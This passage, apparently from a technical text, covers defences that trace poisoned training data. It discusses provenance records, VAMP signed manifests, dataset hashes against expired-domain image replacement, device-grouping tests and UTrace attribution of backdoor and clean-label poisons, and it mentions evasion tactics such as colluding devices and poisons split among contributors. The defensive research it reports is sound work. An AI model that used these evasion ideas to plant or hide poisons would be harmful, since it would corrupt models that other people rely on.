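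Nothing suggests that anyone put the cakes in CC3M to attack a model. They may be versions of one stock illustration with different numbers on top. If so, they would be copies made without intent to harm, even if they affect a model much as poisons would. Copy detection could test this by looking for a shared original, and the web addresses might show whether the images all came from the same seller.

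## Provenance records kept from the time of collection

A similarity search infers where a sample came from. If someone recorded the source when the sample was collected, an investigator may be able to look it up instead. A provenance record that gives only a website or a date can still narrow the search. For example, if a record shows that the source was among 200,000 images that a single project collected, searching only those images instead of a full collection of 100 million reduces the expected number of false matches 500-fold.

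A useful record holds at least six items:

| Item | How it helps an investigator |
|---|---|
| Origin, such as a web address or device | Find other samples from the same place |
| Collection time | Look for an archived copy from that date |
| Content hash | Check whether the sample has changed since |
| Contributor | Find what else the same person supplied |
| Each transformation | Repeat the edit and compare the results |
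| Identifier of the parent sample | Go straight to the source |

An image with a pasted patch needs two parent identifiers, one for the base image and one for the image the patch came from. The record should also include the label, because relabelling a sample doesn't change the hash of its image.

### Tracing a cropped and relabelled image

Suppose a training set contains a picture of a dog labelled "fish". Its identifier is C, and the project has these records:

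| Identifier | Parent | Step | Contributor | Date | Image hash | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Download from a pet website | Web crawler | 4 March | 7a3f... | Dog |
| B | A | Crop to the left half | Ana | 9 March | c81e... | Dog |
| C | B | Change of label | Ben | 2 April | c81e... | Fish |

C's parent is B, which has the same image hash but a different label, so Ben changed only the label. B's parent is A, and their hashes differ, as they would after any crop. To check that Ana did nothing else, the investigator can crop a stored copy of A with the same software and settings, then hash the result. If the hash matches B's, c81e, the crop was the only change, because even a faint added perturbation would have produced a different hash.

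The records don't show why Ben changed the label. It could have been a mistake, so the investigator might look at the other labels Ben changed.

Now suppose Ana saved the cropped picture as a new file and didn't record its parent. The records then lead from C back to B but no further, and comparing hashes can't connect B to A. The investigator has to search for B's source by similarity, but B's date and contributor can narrow the search. If Ana worked only with the project's own images, the source must be among those the project had collected by 9 March.

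If Ben's step had gone unrecorded instead, the dataset would contain the label "fish" while the latest record still listed "dog". The investigator would know that someone had changed the label after 9 March, but not who.

### Signed manifests in VAMP

Anyone who can edit a dataset may also be able to edit its records. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, describe a system called VAMP that makes such changes detectable. It extends an earlier system for authenticating news photographs and videos. VAMP stores each record in a file called a manifest and works as follows:

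1. The publisher hashes the data and labels and puts the hashes in the manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and a certificate links the key to the publisher's identity.
3. Before training, the user checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the data again and compares the results.

If an attacker changes a label after the publisher has signed the manifest, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the attacker also replaces that hash, the signature check fails.

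For large datasets, VAMP can hash each small batch separately. A million examples in batches of 64 would have 15,625 hashes. A single altered example would cause one mismatch, leaving only the 64 examples in that batch to inspect. Changing the batch size requires a new set of hashes.

A manifest can also link to the manifests of its source objects. Stokes and colleagues mostly describe links between whole datasets and models, such as from a fine-tuned model to the model it started from. If every image had its own manifest, the same field could hold the parent identifiers in the dog example. VAMP allows several parents, so it could also record both sources of a pasted image.

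VAMP can write manifests to a distributed ledger, a shared log that preserves the order in which they were published. A signature alone can't establish this order, because the signer's clock may be set to the wrong time. The ledger could therefore help show which of two images came first. Programs often get this order wrong when they infer it from pixels.

VAMP protects training data, software and trained models from changes after they are signed, and can also protect test data. Stokes and colleagues built it as a web service but report no tests against attacks. They also assume that VAMP's own computers, ledger and certificate system are secure.

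### Hashes for web datasets

Lists of web addresses can offer simpler protection by including a hash of each image. Carlini and colleagues recommended this to the maintainers of the datasets they had found vulnerable to attacks through expired domains. Maintainers have since added SHA-256 hashes to six datasets: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B.

Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. With the check turned on, the program hashes each file it downloads and discards the file if the result differs from the maintainer's hash on the list. This blocks replacements through expired domains, but it also discards many images that have changed harmlessly.

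The check is optional, and experience with older datasets suggests that many people won't use it. PubFig and FaceScrub, two lists of face photographs, already had hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined six popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one in each six that could check the hashes.

A hash can reveal that an image was replaced only if the maintainer computed it from the original image. LAION-5B previously came with hashes of each address and caption, which stay the same when someone replaces the image. Nobody saved the original images of LAION-400M, so its new hashes presumably come from a later download. If an attacker had replaced an image before that download, the list would contain the hash of the replacement.

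Three large datasets from 2023, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, were still released without hashes after Carlini and colleagues first published their attack. It is unclear how many newer datasets include hashes or how often people turn on the hash check. In April 2025, ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dated img2dataset's last code update to August 2024.

A list of hashes is also only as trustworthy as its maintainer. Someone who broke into the maintainer's server could change the hashes along with the addresses, or send different lists to different people. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing each list in a public log so users can check that they all received the same one.

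### Testing groups of samples from one origin

Records can also help find poisons before anyone has a suspect. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, consider a model that learns from many devices, a few of which an attacker controls. One poison may barely affect the model, but all the data from a compromised device could have a noticeable effect. Their method works as follows:

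1. Group the samples by one item in their records, such as the device that sent them.
2. Train one model on all the samples and another without one of the groups.
3. Test both models on a small set of trusted samples.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, discard the group.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining group.

With 1,000 samples from ten devices, this means testing ten groups instead of 1,000 samples. Baracaldo and colleagues compared their method with an improved version of RONI, which tests samples individually. The table gives the final model's accuracy on an artificial dataset with two classes and 50 samples per device. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

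| Compromised devices | Clean data only | No defence | RONI | Grouping by device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |

Grouping helped most when the attacker controlled several devices. When only 10% of devices were compromised, it did slightly worse than no defence, perhaps because it discarded data from honest devices. It also needs enough trusted samples. In another test on the same kind of data, it began to help with 120 trusted samples, and with 280 its accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on clean data.

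If there are no trusted samples, Baracaldo and colleagues set aside part of the collected data for testing, but it may also contain poisons, which can hide the damage. In one simulation, a model used a single measurement to separate two classes, and the correct boundary was near 0. Poisons from one device moved the boundary to 2.84. Training without that device moved it back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the model's predictions now conflicted with the device's false labels in the test data. When Baracaldo and colleagues also removed the device's samples from the test data, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. This required records of which test samples came from that device.

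A follow-up by the same researchers, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments* (2018), adds a threshold for discarding a device's data. The method first measures how much accuracy changes when training leaves out groups of trusted samples. It then discards a device's data only if leaving that data out improves accuracy by more than the average of those changes plus one standard deviation. With 300 trusted samples, the method improved the model even when seven of ten devices were compromised. Without trusted samples, it stopped helping once 25% of the data was poisoned.

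Attackers can also use one device to protect another. In a simulation from the follow-up, device A moved the boundary and device B supplied false labels that agreed with the new position. Leaving out A then lowered measured accuracy from 89% to 78%, so A appeared legitimate. The method could still detect B, so Baracaldo and colleagues suggest retesting the remaining devices after each removal. With ten devices, this could take up to about 100 tests instead of ten.

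All these experiments used attacks that lower overall accuracy, and each device sent only poisons or only clean samples. A targeted attack would be harder to catch. The single-poison attack of Shafahi and colleagues, for example, barely changed overall accuracy, so leaving out the poison's group might make no measurable difference unless the trusted set included the target.

### Tracing a failure to a contributor

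*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a model's wrong answer, so it can look for targeted attacks. Several organisations train a model together, using cryptography to keep each one's data secret from the others. After a suspicious error, UTrace tries to identify which organisations supplied the poisoned data without revealing individual samples.

UTrace scores each training sample with GAS, the gradient comparison of Hammoudeh and Lowd. For each contributor, it averages the $k$ highest scores:

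$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{GAS}_{i,(j)},$$

where $\mathrm{GAS}_{i,(j)}$ is contributor $i$'s $j$th-highest score. Suppose a contributor supplied 5,000 images, of which 32 are poisons with a score of 0.9 and the rest have scores near zero. The average over all 5,000 is only about 0.006, but with $k = 32$ it is 0.9. Rose and colleagues found that 32 worked well for several attacks on CIFAR-10, while values below 16 worked less well.

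During training, the system saves compressed gradients and a record of which contributor supplied each sample, so an investigation can go ahead even if the contributors have deleted their data.

Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with a method, used by the earlier system Camel, that makes the model forget one contributor's data and checks whether the error goes away. The method can fail when several contributors supply poisons, because the remaining poisons may be enough to keep the attack working.

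The next table shows the share of malicious contributors that each method identified among ten, at a threshold meant to produce very few false accusations. The subpopulation attack mislabels samples from one part of the data, and Sleeper Agent is a clean-label backdoor.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | UTrace, one malicious | UTrace, four malicious | Forgetting, one malicious | Forgetting, four malicious |
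|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Gradient matching | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

When one malicious contributor used the BadNets attack, the forgetting method wrongly flagged 2.5% of the honest contributors, while UTrace wrongly flagged 0.02%. Rose and colleagues also designed attacks to evade the forgetting method. When they added random labels to the BadNets poisons and split them among four contributors, UTrace still identified 95% of the malicious contributors, while the forgetting method identified none.

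Both methods did poorly against clean-label attacks at this threshold. For gradient matching, however, UTrace always gave a malicious contributor the highest score, even when the score was too low for an accusation. An investigator who already knew that an attack had happened could therefore start with that contributor's data.

UTrace identifies contributors but doesn't search for the images that the poisons were made from. An investigator with permission to see the data could do that by running a similarity search on only the identified contributor's samples.

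### Poisons with valid records, or none

A valid record shows that the data haven't changed since they were recorded, but not that they were clean at the time. In an example from the 2018 paper by Baracaldo and colleagues, a regulator uses sensors around factories to train a model of how emissions affect air quality. A factory manager could release a harmful chemical beside a sensor on days when the air is expected to be clean, so that the model learns that the chemical is harmless. The sensor would measure correctly and sign its readings, so every record would be valid.

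Similarly, an attacker with an ordinary certificate could sign a poisoned dataset in VAMP, and its manifest would pass every check. If anyone discovered the poisoning, the manifest would help investigators find the signer's other datasets.

An attacker outside the system supplies no record, because someone who perturbs a photograph and uploads it to an image host has no reason to name the original. A project could refuse samples without records, but this would exclude much of the web. If it accepts them, its records can begin only when it downloads them, and an investigator has to use similarity search to find out what happened earlier.

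### Altering images before release

Publishers can make such a search easier by preparing their images in advance. In active indexing, the method of Fernandez and colleagues, the publisher slightly alters an image before release so that a fast, approximate index is less likely to miss its copies. A program starts from the original $I_o$ and looks for an image $I$ that minimises

$$\|f(I) - q(f(I_o))\|^2 + \lambda\,\|I - I_o\|^2 .$$

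Here $f$ computes the embedding and $q$ gives the compressed form the index stores. The first term moves the image's embedding towards the stored version, and the second keeps its pixels close to the original. The feature-collision attack uses almost the same formula, with the target's embedding in place of the stored one. The program takes ten steps and makes larger changes in textured areas, where people are less likely to notice them.

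In the main test, the share of edited copies whose original came first in the search rose from 45% to 75%. It rose from 72% to 99% for JPEG copies, but only from 14% to 29% for cropped copies. The paper's abstract and a chapter of the thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) both give the improvement as 40%, but the average in the main test rose by 30 percentage points.

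The benefit is much smaller with index settings that lose fewer sources:

| Index setting | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4,096 cells open | 45% | 75% |
| 16 of 4,096 cells open | 79% | 88% |
| 32 of 512 cells open, less compression | 92% | 94% |

Opening 16 cells helped slightly more than altering the images. It increased the search time only from 0.38 to 0.42 milliseconds, and it also works for images already in circulation. Active indexing, which alters the images, may still be worthwhile for a publisher with a very large collection who can't run a more thorough search. Altering an image takes about 40 milliseconds, or roughly 11 hours for a million images on one graphics processor.

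The alteration works only for a particular embedding network and index, and an attacker may be able to remove it. Fernandez and colleagues tested ordinary edits, so their results don't show whether the alteration would help find the base of a poison.

Altering images could also confuse an investigator, because subtracting the original from the published version would leave a faint pattern that could look like an attack. On average, the largest change to any colour value was about 14.5 levels out of 255, well within the range of the poison perturbations that Han and colleagues tested. A publisher who uses active indexing should therefore keep both versions and record the alteration as a transformation.
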